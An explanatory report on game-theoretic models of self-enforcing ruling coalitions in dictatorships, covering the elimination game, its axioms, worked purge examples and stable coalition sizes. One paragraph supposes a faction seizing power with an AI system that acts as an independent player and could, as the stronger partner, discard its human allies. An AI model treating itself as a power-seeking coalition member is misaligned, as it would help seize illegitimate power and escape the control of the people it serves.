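# Formal models of self-enforcing ruling coalitions in non-democracies

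## Ruling without enforceable agreements

Economists and political scientists use formal models of self-enforcing ruling coalitions to work out which groups can continue to hold power together when nobody outside the group can make its members keep their word. A coalition is self-enforcing if its members' expectations about each other are enough to hold it together. The models belong to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The main line of work began with the working paper *Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006), which studied how a ruling coalition forms where democratic institutions are absent.

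In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) give the traditional definition of a non-democracy as a system in which people, unlike those in a democracy, have no regular opportunity to replace the government by voting. This includes military juntas, single-party states, and monarchies in which the monarch actually governs.

### Why promises do not bind

Egorov and Sonin note that even the most powerful dictator does not rule alone. He needs the support of generals, party officials or rich families, and they want something in return, such as money, posts, a say over policy, or an assurance that he will not have them arrested. In a democracy, much of such a bargain would be written into law, and a party who felt cheated could go to court. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016), in *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics*, treat this as the essential difference between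 the two kinds of regime. People in a dictatorship cannot rely on independent high courts to make their commitments binding, and in the extreme case they can make no commitments at all.

Boix and Svolik (2009) explain in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* why rulers cannot make their agreements enforceable by setting up a court of their own. An authority able to make the dictator and his allies divide the spoils as agreed would be a check on the very powers they wish to monopolise. Their agreement is the only source of political authority in the country, so they have no higher authority to appeal to. A guard strong enough to hold the generals to their deal is also strong enough to remove them, which makes the guard one more member of the group whose promises need a guarantor. A written constitution has the same weakness, so Gehlbach and colleagues warn theorists not to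 take formal institutions in dictatorships at face value, but to explain why anyone would comply with them.

Economists call this a commitment problem: someone would gain now from a promise that others believed, but everyone can see that he will not want to keep it later. Suppose a general needs a colleague's troops to remove a third man, and promises to spare the colleague afterwards. The colleague can foresee that the general will no longer need the troops once the third man is gone. Promises about money fail in much the same way. Boix and Svolik point out that a dictator can cheat his allies by refusing to pay them or by misreporting how much there is to share.

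According to Gehlbach and colleagues, the field usually assumes that autocrats want the same things as democratic politicians (to survive in office, enact their ideas and enjoy the proceeds) and pursue them just as rationally, but with fewer constraints on the means. The argument therefore does not depend on dictators being unusually cruel or greedy.

Regime insiders carried out most of the nonconstitutional removals of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik counts 316 leaders who lost office this way after holding it for at least a day, and he could clearly establish how 303 of them fell. Insiders removed 205, a little over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik classifies all the insider removals as "coup d'état",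 which he defines as any forced removal by insiders, with or without the army, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964.

The figure doesn't quite measure what the models describe. Svolik counts only the fall of leaders, not the removal of generals and ministers by a leader, and he leaves out leaders who died naturally in office or left through an official procedure. The count is therefore good evidence that forced removals of rulers come mainly from insiders, but it is little evidence of how often ruling groups remove their ordinary members.

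### Two older expectations

A *player* is a person or faction that decides as a single unit. Each player has some *power*, a positive number written γ (gamma), representing the ability to prevail by force or pressure. A *coalition* is any non-empty set of players, and its power is the sum of its members' powers. The *ruling coalition* is the one that currently decides. A *purge*, called elimination in the technical papers, is the removal of some members of the ruling coalition by the others. A *payoff* is a number for how well a player does. In the simplest version that Gehlbach and colleagues present, the players left at the end divide a pie in proportion to their power, and those who have been purged get nothing. A subgroup can carry out a purge if all its members agree and together they have more power than the members they want to remove.

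The economist Gordon Tullock claimed in 1987 that juntas tend to shrink to the rule of one man. Rules like these seem to support his claim, because some part of the junta is strong enough to throw out the rest and would have fewer people to share with afterwards. The same is then true of the part that remains.

The political scientist William Riker had made a different prediction in 1962. His "size principle" holds that when one side's gain is the other's loss and allies can pay each other, rational and fully informed players will form coalitions just large enough to win, because any extra member is one more person to pay.

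Butterworth (1971) reported a difficulty in Riker's derivation concerning the step from a coalition's total winnings to a single player's share. This step matters a great deal for a ruling group because a colonel deciding whether to join a plot cares about his own share and whether he will still be around to enjoy it.

Riker's size principle is also in tension with purges. In a parliament, the losing side keeps its seats, so a newly formed majority continues to need all its votes. A purge removes the losers, so the smallest winning coalition of the old group becomes the whole of the new group, which usually has more members than a winning coalition now needs. Applying the principle repeatedly to those who remain gives a result that looks much like Tullock's.

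### Why groups last anyway

Many ruling groups seem to last, which needs explaining if winners can always purge. Boix and Svolik observe that single-ruler dictatorships are a minority of authoritarian regimes. Most dictatorships since 1950 have had a legislature or at least one political party, and between 1950 and 1990 the proportion with a party ranged from 80 to 90 percent. Those with neither often have a politburo or a ruling council. This evidence is only suggestive, since a dictator can keep a parliament for show. Egorov and Sonin cite work by Newson and Trebbi, who argue that many non-democracies are normally in a balance between factions that cannot defeat each other.

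A ruling coalition's survival is harder to explain when some members could certainly throw out the rest than when no faction can defeat another. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that members hold back from a purge they could win when they expect to be purged next.

Suppose three officers have powers 2, 3 and 4. No officer alone can remove the other two, because even the strongest has 4 against their combined 5, but any two can remove the third. Gehlbach and colleagues give this argument in general form; the numbers and the shares are this report's own calculation.

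We solve a problem like this by *backward induction*. We first work out what players would do in the last situations that could arise, then what they would do earlier, given that they can foresee those later choices.

When only two officers remain, the stronger removes the other and takes the whole pie. Nobody is left to punish him, and no earlier promise changes what he gains. In a group of three, each possible purge leaves a pair, and the officers know that the stronger of the two will then remove the other.

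| Purge | What follows | Weaker partner ends with | Weaker partner's share if nobody purges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 remove 4 | 3 removes 2 | nothing | 2/9 |
| 2 and 4 remove 3 | 4 removes 2 | nothing | 2/9 |
| 3 and 4 remove 2 | 4 removes 3 | nothing | 3/9 |

In every row, the stronger partner would want to go ahead with the purge because he would end up with everything. But he needs the help of the weaker partner, who would lose his modest share and get nothing. So no purge gets enough support, and all three officers stay. The coalition does not shrink as Tullock described, nor does Riker's smallest winning coalition form, which would consist of the officers with powers 2 and 3.

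If promises were binding, the officers with powers 2 and 3 could agree to remove the strongest officer and then leave each other alone. Dividing the pie in proportion to power, they would get 40 and 60 percent, compared with about 22 and 33 percent in the group of three, so both would sign. In this example, then, the strongest officer keeps his place because the other two cannot trust each other. The lack of enforceable agreements puts every officer at risk, but it also makes plots hard to organize.

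Backward induction produces a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onwards. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, each player has a complete plan covering every situation that could arise, and in each of those situations no player could do better by departing from his own plan while the others keep to theirs. Because this condition applies even to situations that never arise, it rules out promises and threats that nobody would carry out when the moment came. For example, it excludes any set of plans in which the officer with power 3 helps to remove the strongest man and then spares the weakest, because once he is alone with the weakest, he does better by breaking his word. This seems the right standard for a world without courts.

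The argument makes strong assumptions about the officers. The weakest man must look two steps ahead and know how strong everyone is. If he is short-sighted, or believes an old friend who swears to protect him, the purge goes through and he is the next victim. The argument also assumes that the stronger side always wins, that it loses nothing in the fighting, and that nobody's power changes along the way. Egorov and Sonin caution against treating a small game, however convenient, as a description of an actual dictatorship. They say a game between a dictator and one subordinate represents a regime about as fully as a game between an owner and a manager represents a firm. The officers' example does establish that a group can hold together with no court and no dominant leader to punish traitors, which Tullock's reasoning had seemed to rule out.

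The three-player case is easy. With four or more, a subgroup that wins a purge may itself be stable, so its weaker members have nothing to fear from joining. Gehlbach and colleagues note that even the most powerful player can then be purged. Acemoglu and colleagues built a formal game that determines the outcome in such cases for groups of any size.

The question now also arises for a human faction that takes power with the help of an AI system. Rulers have needed allies because, as Boix and Svolik observe, most do not directly control enough resources to govern alone. An AI system that could do much of the work of soldiers, police and officials would weaken that need, and a faction might hope to rule with far fewer people. Whether the faction could stay together depends on whether the AI is a tool or a player. If it is a tool, its power adds to that of whoever commands it, and the faction's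 members still have to worry about one another. If the AI makes its own decisions, it is a player. If the faction also acts as a single player, they form a coalition of two, and in the officers' example the stronger member of a pair had no reason to keep the weaker.

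## The elimination game and how to compute its outcome

In a group of four, an officer considering joining a plot has to know whether the three who would remain are safe from one another, which depends on the pairs within that trio. Acemoglu and colleagues published a game for such cases in 2008, along with a short procedure for computing who remains at the end.

### Powers, votes and payoffs

The game begins with a ruling coalition N of any finite size. Player i has power γi, and γ(X) stands for the total power of a coalition X. The *threshold*, written α, is a number from 1/2 up to just under 1 that fixes how large an advantage one side needs before it can remove the other. A subgroup Y is *winning* within X if

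γ(Y) > αγ(X).

This is the same as requiring Y to have more than α/(1 − α) times the power of the people it would remove. When α is 1/2, which is *majority rule*, Y only has to be stronger than they are. When α is 2/3, it has to be more than twice as strong, and if α is close enough to 1, no subgroup can remove anyone. The players decide by voting, and each vote is weighted by power. The votes represent the use of force, so a general who votes for a purge is committing his troops to it.

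The *ultimate ruling coalition* is the coalition that remains when all purges are over. Player i's payoff if this turns out to be X is wi(X), and the model makes three assumptions about it:

- A player prefers any ultimate ruling coalition that includes him to any that does not.
- Between two that both include him, he prefers the one in which he has the larger share of the power.
- Between two that both leave him out, he does not care.

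A player's own power is fixed, so his share of a coalition's power is larger when the coalition's total power is smaller. Everyone who belongs to both of two rival coalitions therefore prefers the weaker one. The standard example is proportional division of the pie, with wi(X) = γi/γ(X) for a member of X and 0 for anyone else. The proofs use only the three assumptions, not this formula.

These payoffs also assume that players cannot make binding promises. Two players with powers 1 and 10 cannot agree in advance to share equally if they come to rule, because the division depends only on who is in the coalition. To support proportional sharing, *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin 2006), the first version of the paper, cites studies of parliamentary governments, where a party's share of cabinet posts rises in line with its share of seats. Those governments are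 democracies, so the studies are weak evidence of how a junta divides the spoils.

### How play proceeds

Each round of the game goes as follows.

1. Chance picks a member of the current ruling coalition to make a proposal. He names a subgroup that includes himself. He may also name the whole coalition, which amounts to proposing that the purges stop.
2. The members of the named subgroup vote one after another, in random order. Everyone outside it counts as voting no.
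3. If the yes voters are a winning subgroup of the current coalition, the proposal passes. If it was a proposal to keep everyone, the game ends. Otherwise the players outside the named subgroup are out for good, the subgroup becomes the ruling coalition, and a new round begins.
4. If the proposal fails, chance picks another member who has not yet proposed in this round. Once everyone has had a turn and nothing has passed, the current coalition is the ultimate ruling coalition.

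Every purge removes at least one player, so the game has to end. A game that starts with n players takes at most n(n + 1)/2 proposals, or ten for a group of four. A player's final payoff is wᵢ for the coalition that remains, minus a very small amount ε for each purge he survives.

It matters that the officers vote in turn. In the first version of the paper everyone voted at once, and Acemoglu and colleagues show what can go wrong with an example of four officers whose powers are 3, 4, 5 and 10. (Each officer is named by his power, so Officer 10 is the strongest and {3, 4, 5} is the coalition of the other three.) Under majority rule the three weaker officers, with a combined power of 12, could throw out Officer 10, and all three would benefit. But the purge needs all of their votes, and if each expects the others to vote no, his own yes changes nothing. It is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium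 for everybody always to vote no, in which case Officer 10 survives only because the others fail to coordinate.

In that first version, they excluded such outcomes with a stricter standard of equilibrium. They worked backwards from the end of the game and, taking later play as settled, kept only votes that were best for a player however the others voted at that moment. In the later version, they changed the game so that the officers vote in turn. If the first two have voted yes, the last decides the outcome alone, and he votes yes because he gains. The first two can foresee this, so ordinary subgame perfection is enough to exclude the unwanted outcomes.

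### Why each purge costs a little

Suppose purges don't directly reduce payoffs, and take officers with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10 under majority rule. Their total is 23, so a purge needs more than 11.5. The coalition that lasts is {4, 7, 10}, as calculated below, so Officer 2 is removed. But Officer 10 would rather rule alone, and he can if Officer 2 helps. Together they have 12, enough to remove the other two, and Officer 10 can then remove Officer 2. Officer 2 ends up with nothing either way, so he loses nothing by agreeing.

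Acemoglu and colleagues show that this leads to an equilibrium in which the ruling coalition depends on who is randomly chosen to propose first. If Officer 2 or Officer 10 is chosen, Officer 10 rules alone and gets the whole pie. If Officer 4 or Officer 7 is chosen, {4, 7, 10} forms and Officer 10 gets 10/21 of the pie.

A positive ε removes this equilibrium. Officer 2 now loses a little by helping and gains nothing, so he refuses. ε can represent the effort of organising a purge and the new group that follows. Acemoglu and colleagues make it small enough that it never outweighs any other difference in payoffs, so it affects a player's choice only when he would otherwise be indifferent.

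This works mathematically, but it is fragile in a real junta because it assumes that a man who will be eliminated anyway doesn't care who rules after him. An officer who hated the colleagues plotting against him might help the strongest man destroy them first, and a grudge only slightly larger than ε would be enough.

### Four axioms

Rules about who speaks first are always somewhat arbitrary, so Acemoglu and colleagues also approach the problem without them, by writing down axioms, or conditions that any sensible answer should meet. These are conditions on φ, where φ(X) is the set of coalitions that could end up ruling if the ruling coalition starts as X. This set usually has a single member.

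| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | There is always an outcome, and no outsider joins | φ(X) is not empty; if Y ∈ φ(X), then Y ⊆ X |
| Power | The coalition that ends up ruling was strong enough to remove the rest | If Y ∈ φ(X), then γ(Y) > αγ(X) |
| Self-enforcement | Once it rules, it does not purge itself | If Y ∈ φ(X), then Y ∈ φ(Y) |
| Rationality | Of the subgroups that can win and would last, the players choose the weakest | If Y ∈ φ(X), Z ⊆ X, γ(Z) > αγ(X) and Z ∈ φ(Z), then Z ∉ φ(X) exactly when γ(Y) < γ(Z) |

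A coalition X is *self-enforcing* if X ∈ φ(X), which means that a group starting as X can stay as it is.

Under the rationality axiom, players choose the weakest subgroup that could win and would last. To see why, suppose Y and Z both meet these conditions and Y has less power. Each has more than half of the total power, so they have at least one member in common. Members of both prefer Y, where their shares of power are larger. The remaining members of Y also prefer it, because they would be excluded if Z ruled. Everyone in Y therefore prefers Y to Z, and by assumption they have enough power to impose that choice.

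This theory differs from Riker's in its self-enforcement axiom. Without that axiom, the players would form the weakest subgroup that could win, whether or not its members could trust each other afterwards.

### The recursive rule

The axioms lead to a procedure that anyone can carry out with pencil and paper, at least for small groups. A single player is always self-enforcing, since there is nobody left to remove him. For any larger coalition X, we first list every smaller subgroup that is both winning within X and self-enforcing:

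M(X) = {Z ⊂ X, Z ≠ X : γ(Z) > αγ(X) and Z ∈ φ(Z)}.

We then add X itself to the list and choose whichever coalition on it has the least power:

φ(X) = the coalition with the smallest γ among those in M(X) and X.

X always has more power than any of its subgroups, so X survives intact only if M(X) is empty. A coalition is therefore self-enforcing exactly when it contains no smaller subgroup that is both winning and self-enforcing. This definition is recursive but not circular, because the test for a group of four depends only on groups of three or fewer, the test for a group of three depends only on pairs and single players, and so on down.

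Three officers with powers 3, 4 and 5 have a total power of 12, so under majority rule a subgroup needs more than 6 to win. No officer can win alone, but every pair can, with combined powers of 7, 8 and 9. No pair is self-enforcing, however, because its stronger member holds a majority of the pair's power and could eliminate the other. M(X) is therefore empty. As with powers 2, 3 and 4, all three officers stay, and here they receive 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 of the pie.

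Adding Officer 10 raises the total power to 22, so a purge needs more than 11. Officer 10 cannot reach that alone, and neither can any pair of the other three officers, since the pairs' combined powers are 7, 8 and 9. That leaves seven smaller subgroups that can win.

| Winning subgroup | Power | What would happen next | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3, 4, 5} | 12 | Nobody can win alone, and no pair would last | Yes |
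| {3, 10} | 13 | 10 removes 3 | No |
| {4, 10} | 14 | 10 removes 4 | No |
| {5, 10} | 15 | 10 removes 5 | No |
| {3, 4, 10} | 17 | 10 removes both, who have 7 | No |
| {3, 5, 10} | 18 | 10 removes both, who have 8 | No |
| {4, 5, 10} | 19 | 10 removes both, who have 9 | No |

Only {3, 4, 5} can both win and last. The strongest officer goes, and the others' shares rise from 14, 18 and 23 percent of the pie to 25, 33 and 42 percent. (The tables and percentages are this report's own working; Acemoglu and colleagues give the two groups of four and their outcomes.)

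Officer 10 needs a partner but is too strong to be a safe one. He can offer any of the others a place beside him, but whoever accepts will soon be alone with him and unable to resist him. The other three are acceptable to each other because they are weaker.

Such groups do not always turn on their strongest member, as the officers with powers 2, 4, 7 and 10 show. Their powers total 23, so a subgroup needs more than 11.5. No officer has that much alone, and the pairs without Officer 10 have only 6, 9 and 11.

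| Winning subgroup | Power | What would happen next | Self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 10} | 12 | 10 removes 2 | No |
| {2, 4, 7} | 13 | 7 removes both, who have 6 | No |
| {4, 10} | 14 | 10 removes 4 | No |
| {2, 4, 10} | 16 | 10 removes both, who have 6 | No |
| {7, 10} | 17 | 10 removes 7 | No |
| {2, 7, 10} | 19 | 10 removes both, who have 9 | No |
| {4, 7, 10} | 21 | 4 and 7 together have 11, so nobody can win alone, and no pair would last | Yes |

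This time the weakest officer, Officer 2, is eliminated. Officers 4 and 7 can safely keep Officer 10 because together they are just strong enough to stop him. Officers 2 and 4 would not join Officer 7 in eliminating Officer 10, because they know that in {2, 4, 7} Officer 7 would be strong enough to eliminate them both.

The winners gain little because the victim's share was less than 9 percent. Officer 4's share rises by about 2 percent of the pie, Officer 7's by 3 and Officer 10's by 4. If fighting or lost revenue from a purge took 5 percent of the pie from each survivor, none of them would want the purge and all four officers would stay. In {3, 4, 5, 10}, the survivors would still gain substantially after the same loss. The assumption that purges cause almost no losses therefore matters much more for predictions about weak members than for predictions about strong ones.

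Riker's principle, with size measured by power, predicts that the weakest winning subgroup will rule. This happens to be right for {3, 4, 5, 10}, where that subgroup, {3, 4, 5}, is also the one that lasts. For {2, 4, 7, 10} it predicts {2, 10}, but the member with power 10 would immediately eliminate the other.

The rule is simple to state, but the number of subgroups to check grows quickly with the size of the group. A group of four has 15 non-empty subgroups, a group of ten has 1,023, and a group of twenty has more than a million. Real politicians don't check them all. In a small junta, they might reach the same answer by rules of thumb, because there are few dangerous combinations and everyone has thought about them for years. This is much less plausible for a central committee of several dozen people, unless the committee really consists of a handful of factions.

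### Why the axioms and the game agree

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that exactly one φ satisfies the four axioms, and that the recursive rule produces it. If the powers are also *generic*, meaning that no two coalitions have the same total power, then φ gives a single outcome for every starting coalition.

An outcome always exists, since the rule chooses the smallest of finitely many numbers and X itself is always a candidate. For uniqueness, suppose that two different versions of φ both satisfied the axioms. They agree about single players, so there is a smallest group size at which they disagree. Take a group X of that size for which the first version allows Y as an outcome and the second allows Z but not Y. The two versions agree about all smaller groups, so they agree about which smaller groups are self-enforcing. By the rationality axiom, the second version can exclude Y only because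 Z has less power. But then the same axiom requires the first version to exclude Y too, which contradicts the assumption that it allowed Y.

Ties in power can prevent the model from predicting a single outcome. If three officers have equal power, any two of them can remove the third, and the two who remain are safe because neither has more than half of their combined power. Any of the three pairs could therefore be the outcome. Powers picked at random from a continuous range would almost never produce a tie, so ties are less of a concern when power comes from armies or wealth. But they are normal in a committee whose members have one vote each.

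Two further theorems connect φ to the game. For every coalition K in φ(N), there is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which K rules after at most one purge, regardless of the random order of proposers and voters. If powers are generic, so that there is only one such K, every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to it, though players' strategies may differ between equilibria.

The proof of the existence theorem constructs an equilibrium in which players behave fairly naturally. Each proposer names his favourite coalition, which is the weakest subgroup that includes him, can win and would last. If there is none, he proposes to keep everyone. Each voter considers which coalition would finally survive if the proposal passed. He votes no if that coalition excludes him, or if he expects another proposal soon that suits him at least as well. Otherwise he votes yes.

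In {3, 4, 5, 10}, if Officer 10 proposes first, he has no favourite smaller coalition, so he proposes keeping all four. The others vote this down because they know that one of them will soon propose {3, 4, 5}. All three then vote for that proposal, which eliminates Officer 10, and agree to stop. Acemoglu and colleagues then check that no player could gain by changing a single move and then returning to the plan. In a finite game, this is enough to show that no more elaborate departure would benefit a player either.

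The proof that every equilibrium gives the same result works backwards from the end of the game. Several equilibria can exist only where a player is indifferent between two moves. With generic powers, no player is indifferent between two ruling coalitions that both include him. The proof also requires ε at this step, because without it Officer 2 could be indifferent and hand the whole pie to Officer 10. Players can still be indifferent between moves, but only when the choice doesn't affect who rules.

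At most one purge takes place in equilibrium, even in a large group. Players hold back from other purges because they expect further betrayals to follow, so those betrayals never occur. If a real regime goes through one purge after another, either something changed between them, such as a death or a shift in power, or its members did not foresee the later purges.

The first version of the paper reaches the same outcome using the *core*, a concept from the branch of game theory that studies what groups can achieve without describing their moves. A division of the pie is in the core if no group could enforce another division that all its members prefer. Acemoglu and colleagues adapt this by letting a winning group impose only divisions that would survive inside the smaller group. For example, Officers 4 and 5 would both like to cut Officer 3 out and split the pie 4/9 and 5/9. They cannot enforce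 this, because once only those two are left, Officer 5 can take everything. Under this rule, the division 3/12, 4/12 and 5/12 is the only one in the core.

Acemoglu and colleagues find this agreement reassuring but concede that it is perhaps unsurprising, since they built the same two requirements, enough power and no stable breakaway group, into each approach. The agreement shows that the result does not depend on the exact order of proposals, but it does not show whether real ruling groups behave this way.

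### Coalition-proof equilibrium

The idea that only credible plots count is older than this model. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) argue that *Nash equilibrium* is too weak a test when players can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. In a Nash equilibrium, no single player can gain by changing his plan while the others keep to theirs, but several players may arrange to change their plans together.

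Moreno and Wooders (1996) explain that it is too strict to require that no group could ever gain by jointly changing its plans, because a plot could then upset an agreement even when the plotters would go on to betray each other. A coalition-proof equilibrium has to withstand only joint changes of plan that are themselves self-enforcing, meaning that no smaller group among the plotters could gain from a further self-enforcing change. The elimination game uses the same recursion.

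In the general theory, plotters change their strategies and everyone remains in the game, whereas in the elimination game a successful plot removes the losers and leaves a smaller group with its own balance of power. Many games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, but the elimination game always has an outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues report that, with generic powers, its subgame-perfect equilibria are exactly those that pass a version of the coalition-proof test designed for games played over several rounds.

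### What the model takes for granted

Everyone in the model knows everyone's power. Small mistakes about power usually do no harm, but a mistake that reverses a comparison can be fatal. Suppose Officers 4 and 7 believe the strongest man has power 10, but he has 12. If they knew the truth, all four officers would stay (this report's own calculation), because Officers 4 and 7 have only 11 between them and need Officer 2 to stop him. Believing that he has 10, they vote to remove Officer 2, and the strongest man can then remove them both.

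The model also assumes that a coalition's power is exactly the sum of its members' powers. Three officers who distrust one another may fight less effectively than that sum implies. If {3, 4, 5} lost a fifth of its strength to poor coordination, its power would fall to 9.6, and it could not remove Officer 10, whose power is 10. Other combinations could be stronger than the sum of their parts, such as an army and the secret police that knows where its opponents are.

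Because powers are fixed, the winners do not take over the weapons of the people they have purged. This is a serious gap in a theory of purges, because leaders often remove a rival in order to take over his troops or ministry. Jandoc and Juarez (2017) study games in which the winners grow stronger as they receive more of the resource. According to the dissertation *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, if power changes with a player's share, the chosen coalition may not be self-enforcing unless one restricts either the possible powers or the coalitions that can form.

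The players cannot buy each other off. Officer 10, about to lose everything to {3, 4, 5}, would give Officer 3 half of the pie to change sides, but he can only promise it, because nobody receives anything until the purges are over. The model leaves out cash paid in advance, which would not require a promise. Even if he were paid in advance, Officer 3 would have to consider how long he could keep the money once he was alone with Officer 10.

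Acemoglu and colleagues add a stage in which some players can merge permanently into a party that acts as one player, to show how much the outcome depends on the lack of binding agreements. The weakest winning subgroup then forms a party and rules, in line with Riker's principle. With officers 2, 4, 7 and 10, officer 2, whom the others would otherwise purge, rules with officer 10. In the later version of the paper, they describe the lack of commitment as crucial to their results and say that they could relax some other assumptions, for instance by letting players sometimes prefer a larger coalition.

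Finally, purged players never return and have no further say. This is reasonable if a purge means execution, but much less so if it means exile, early retirement or a distant ambassadorship, since people have returned to power from those positions. Jandoc and Juarez also let losers take part in later rounds. Acemoglu and colleagues say that they ruled out returns to keep the mathematics manageable. They say the two most important tasks for future work are to give sidelined players a say in later decisions and to extend the theory to repeated games in which circumstances change.

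## How size and strength decide who survives

The recursive rule gives an answer for one list of powers at a time. Acemoglu and colleagues also prove general results, several of them counterintuitive, about how large a lasting group can be and how strength affects its members.

### Which sizes last

Suppose first that majority rule applies and the officers have nearly equal power, meaning that any larger group of them has more power than any smaller one. Small differences in power between officers remain, so there are no ties.

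As in the earlier examples, one officer is self-enforcing, a pair is not, and a trio is, because none of its pairs would last. A group of four is unstable because any three members can purge the fourth and then form a stable trio. Groups of five and six are also unstable, because any trio has a majority in a group of five, and the three strongest members of a group of six have slightly more than half of the power. A group of seven is stable because a purge needs at least four officers, and the remaining group of four, five or six would not last.

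By the same argument, a stable group of seven can break up any group of eight to fourteen, but it is not a majority of fifteen. Each stable size is one more than twice the previous one, which gives 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and so on, or 2^k − 1 for a whole number k.

A group of any other size shrinks to the largest of these sizes below its own, so a committee of ten nearly equal officers becomes a committee of seven. Any seven of the ten can win, and the recursive rule selects the weakest subgroup that can win and would last. The seven weakest therefore purge the three strongest (this report's own calculation), so an officer can lose his place because he is slightly stronger than the others.

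Acemoglu and colleagues give a simple test for whether powers are close enough. Choose a reference value λ, work out by what fraction each officer's power differs from it, and add up these fractions without regard to sign. If

Σ |γj/λ − 1| < 1,

the officers count as nearly equal. Seven officers pass if each is within 14 percent of the reference value. For fifteen officers the margin falls to about 6 percent (this report's own calculation), and it is hard to believe that fifteen ministers or generals would often be so evenly matched.

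For a general threshold α, the stable sizes start at k(1) = 1 and follow the formula

k(m) = ⌊k(m − 1)/α⌋ + 1,

where the half-brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A stable group of k officers can purge the rest of any larger group with up to k/α members. The next stable size is therefore the first whole number above k/α.

With α = 0.6, pairs last because one officer has only about half of the pair's power, but trios break up because two officers have about two-thirds of the power. In a group of four, two officers have too little power to remove the others, and three have enough but would not last as a trio, so all four stay. Four officers can break up a group of five or six but not a group of seven, so seven last. Seven officers can break up any group of eight to eleven but not a group of twelve.

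| Threshold α | First five stable sizes |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 |
| 0.6 | 1, 2, 4, 7, 12 |
| 0.7 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 |
| 0.8 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 |
| 0.9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

(The table applies the formula and is this report's own calculation.)

A ruling council of four can still be stable under majority rule. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when powers can be unequal, a self-enforcing coalition can have any size except two. They make each officer stronger than all the earlier ones combined, except the last, who is slightly weaker than the others combined, as with powers of 2, 3, 6 and 10. The officer with power 10 could overpower any two of the others, so he is not a safe partner in any smaller group. The other three have a combined power of 11 and could purge him, but the officer with power 6 would then overpower the remaining two, so all four stay.

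Under majority rule, three officers all stay if none of them has more than half of the power. If every division of power were equally likely, this would happen a quarter of the time (this report's own calculation), and one officer would rule alone the rest of the time.

### Small changes in power and changes of membership

Small changes in power generally leave the ruling coalition unchanged. Power affects the outcome only through a finite number of comparisons, such as whether a subgroup has more than α times the power of the whole group, or which of two coalitions is weaker. Unless one of these comparisons is an exact tie, a small enough change in power or in α reverses none of them, so the same people rule.

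Under majority rule, the strongest officer in {3, 4, 5} could become much stronger without breaking up the coalition. His strength could rise from 5 to just under 7 and all three would stay, because he still could not overpower the other two combined.

Under majority rule, adding any one person to a self-enforcing coalition, or removing any one member, always makes it no longer self-enforcing.

If two self-enforcing coalitions with no members in common merge, the combined group is not self-enforcing. The stronger coalition has a majority of their combined power and would last on its own, so it can purge the other. Since a single player is always self-enforcing, a self-enforcing coalition cannot take in even one newcomer without someone having to go.

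A self-enforcing junta that loses one member is no longer self-enforcing. Suppose the remaining officers were self-enforcing. Putting the lost member back would add a newcomer to a stable group, which always makes it unstable. But the junta was stable with him in it, so the remaining officers cannot be stable. One natural death can therefore set off a purge among people who had no quarrel before. The paper that presents the model suggests this happened in Stalin's Politburo.

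These results are consistent with each other. Adding a man with almost no power makes the group unstable, but the old members then remove him, so this very small change leaves the same people in power. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this holds for any newcomers whose combined power is small enough.

A stronger newcomer can displace an existing member. If an officer with power 3.5 joins {3, 4, 5}, the weakest winning subgroup that would last is {3, 3.5, 4}, so Officer 5 loses his place (this report's own calculation). Officer 5 therefore has good reason to oppose the appointment, even though the newcomer is weaker and could not harm him alone.

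This fragility is a feature of majority rule. When α is above 2/3, nearly equal pairs and nearly equal trios are both self-enforcing, so if a trio loses a member, the remaining pair lasts.

### A higher threshold can shrink the group

A higher α means that an attacker needs a larger advantage. In a junta, α could rise because officers have fortified their barracks or hired bodyguards. Each purge becomes harder, so one might expect more people to stay in the ruling coalition.

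But bodyguards, who raise the share α of a group's total power needed for a purge, also protect the plotters from one another. In {3, 4, 5}, where each number is an officer's power, Officer 3 refuses under majority rule to help Officer 4 purge Officer 5, because Officer 4 would then purge him too. Once α exceeds 4/7, Officer 4 can't do that, since his power of 4 is less than α times the pair's total of 7. Officer 3 can then safely join him, and as long as α is below 7/12, the two have enough power to purge Officer 5.

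Acemoglu and colleagues use this narrow range, from 0.571 to 0.583, to prove that a higher threshold can make the ruling coalition smaller. Checking all three pairs at every threshold shows that the effect is much broader. The table is this report's own calculation and leaves out the exact boundaries.

| Threshold α | Who rules | Who loses his place |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 to 5/9 | {3, 4, 5} | Nobody |
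| 5/9 to 4/7 | {4, 5} | Officer 3 |
| 4/7 to 7/12 | {3, 4} | Officer 5 |
| 7/12 to 5/8 | {4, 5} | Officer 3 |
| 5/8 to 2/3 | {3, 5} | Officer 4 |
| 2/3 to 3/4 | {4, 5} | Officer 3 |
| Above 3/4 | {3, 4, 5} | Nobody |

The trio breaks up at every threshold between 5/9 and 3/4. The victim depends on the threshold, but over most of that range it is the weakest officer.

The same thing happens to three officers of nearly equal power. The trio is stable at α = 1/2, becomes unstable when α rises slightly, and is stable again once α passes 2/3, because no pair can then win. As α approaches 1, every group becomes stable. A modest increase in protection is therefore worse for the trio than no increase or a large one. This assumes that the protection covers everyone equally. If only Officer 5 hired bodyguards, that would be more like an increase in his own power, which has different effects.

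### When strength costs a player his place

Suppose five officers have powers 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21 under majority rule. Their total power is 68, so a purge needs more than 34. The ruling coalition is {2, 20, 21}. Officer 21 is its strongest member, but the other two have a combined power of 22, just enough to stop him from purging them. He gets 21/43 of the pie, or 49 percent.

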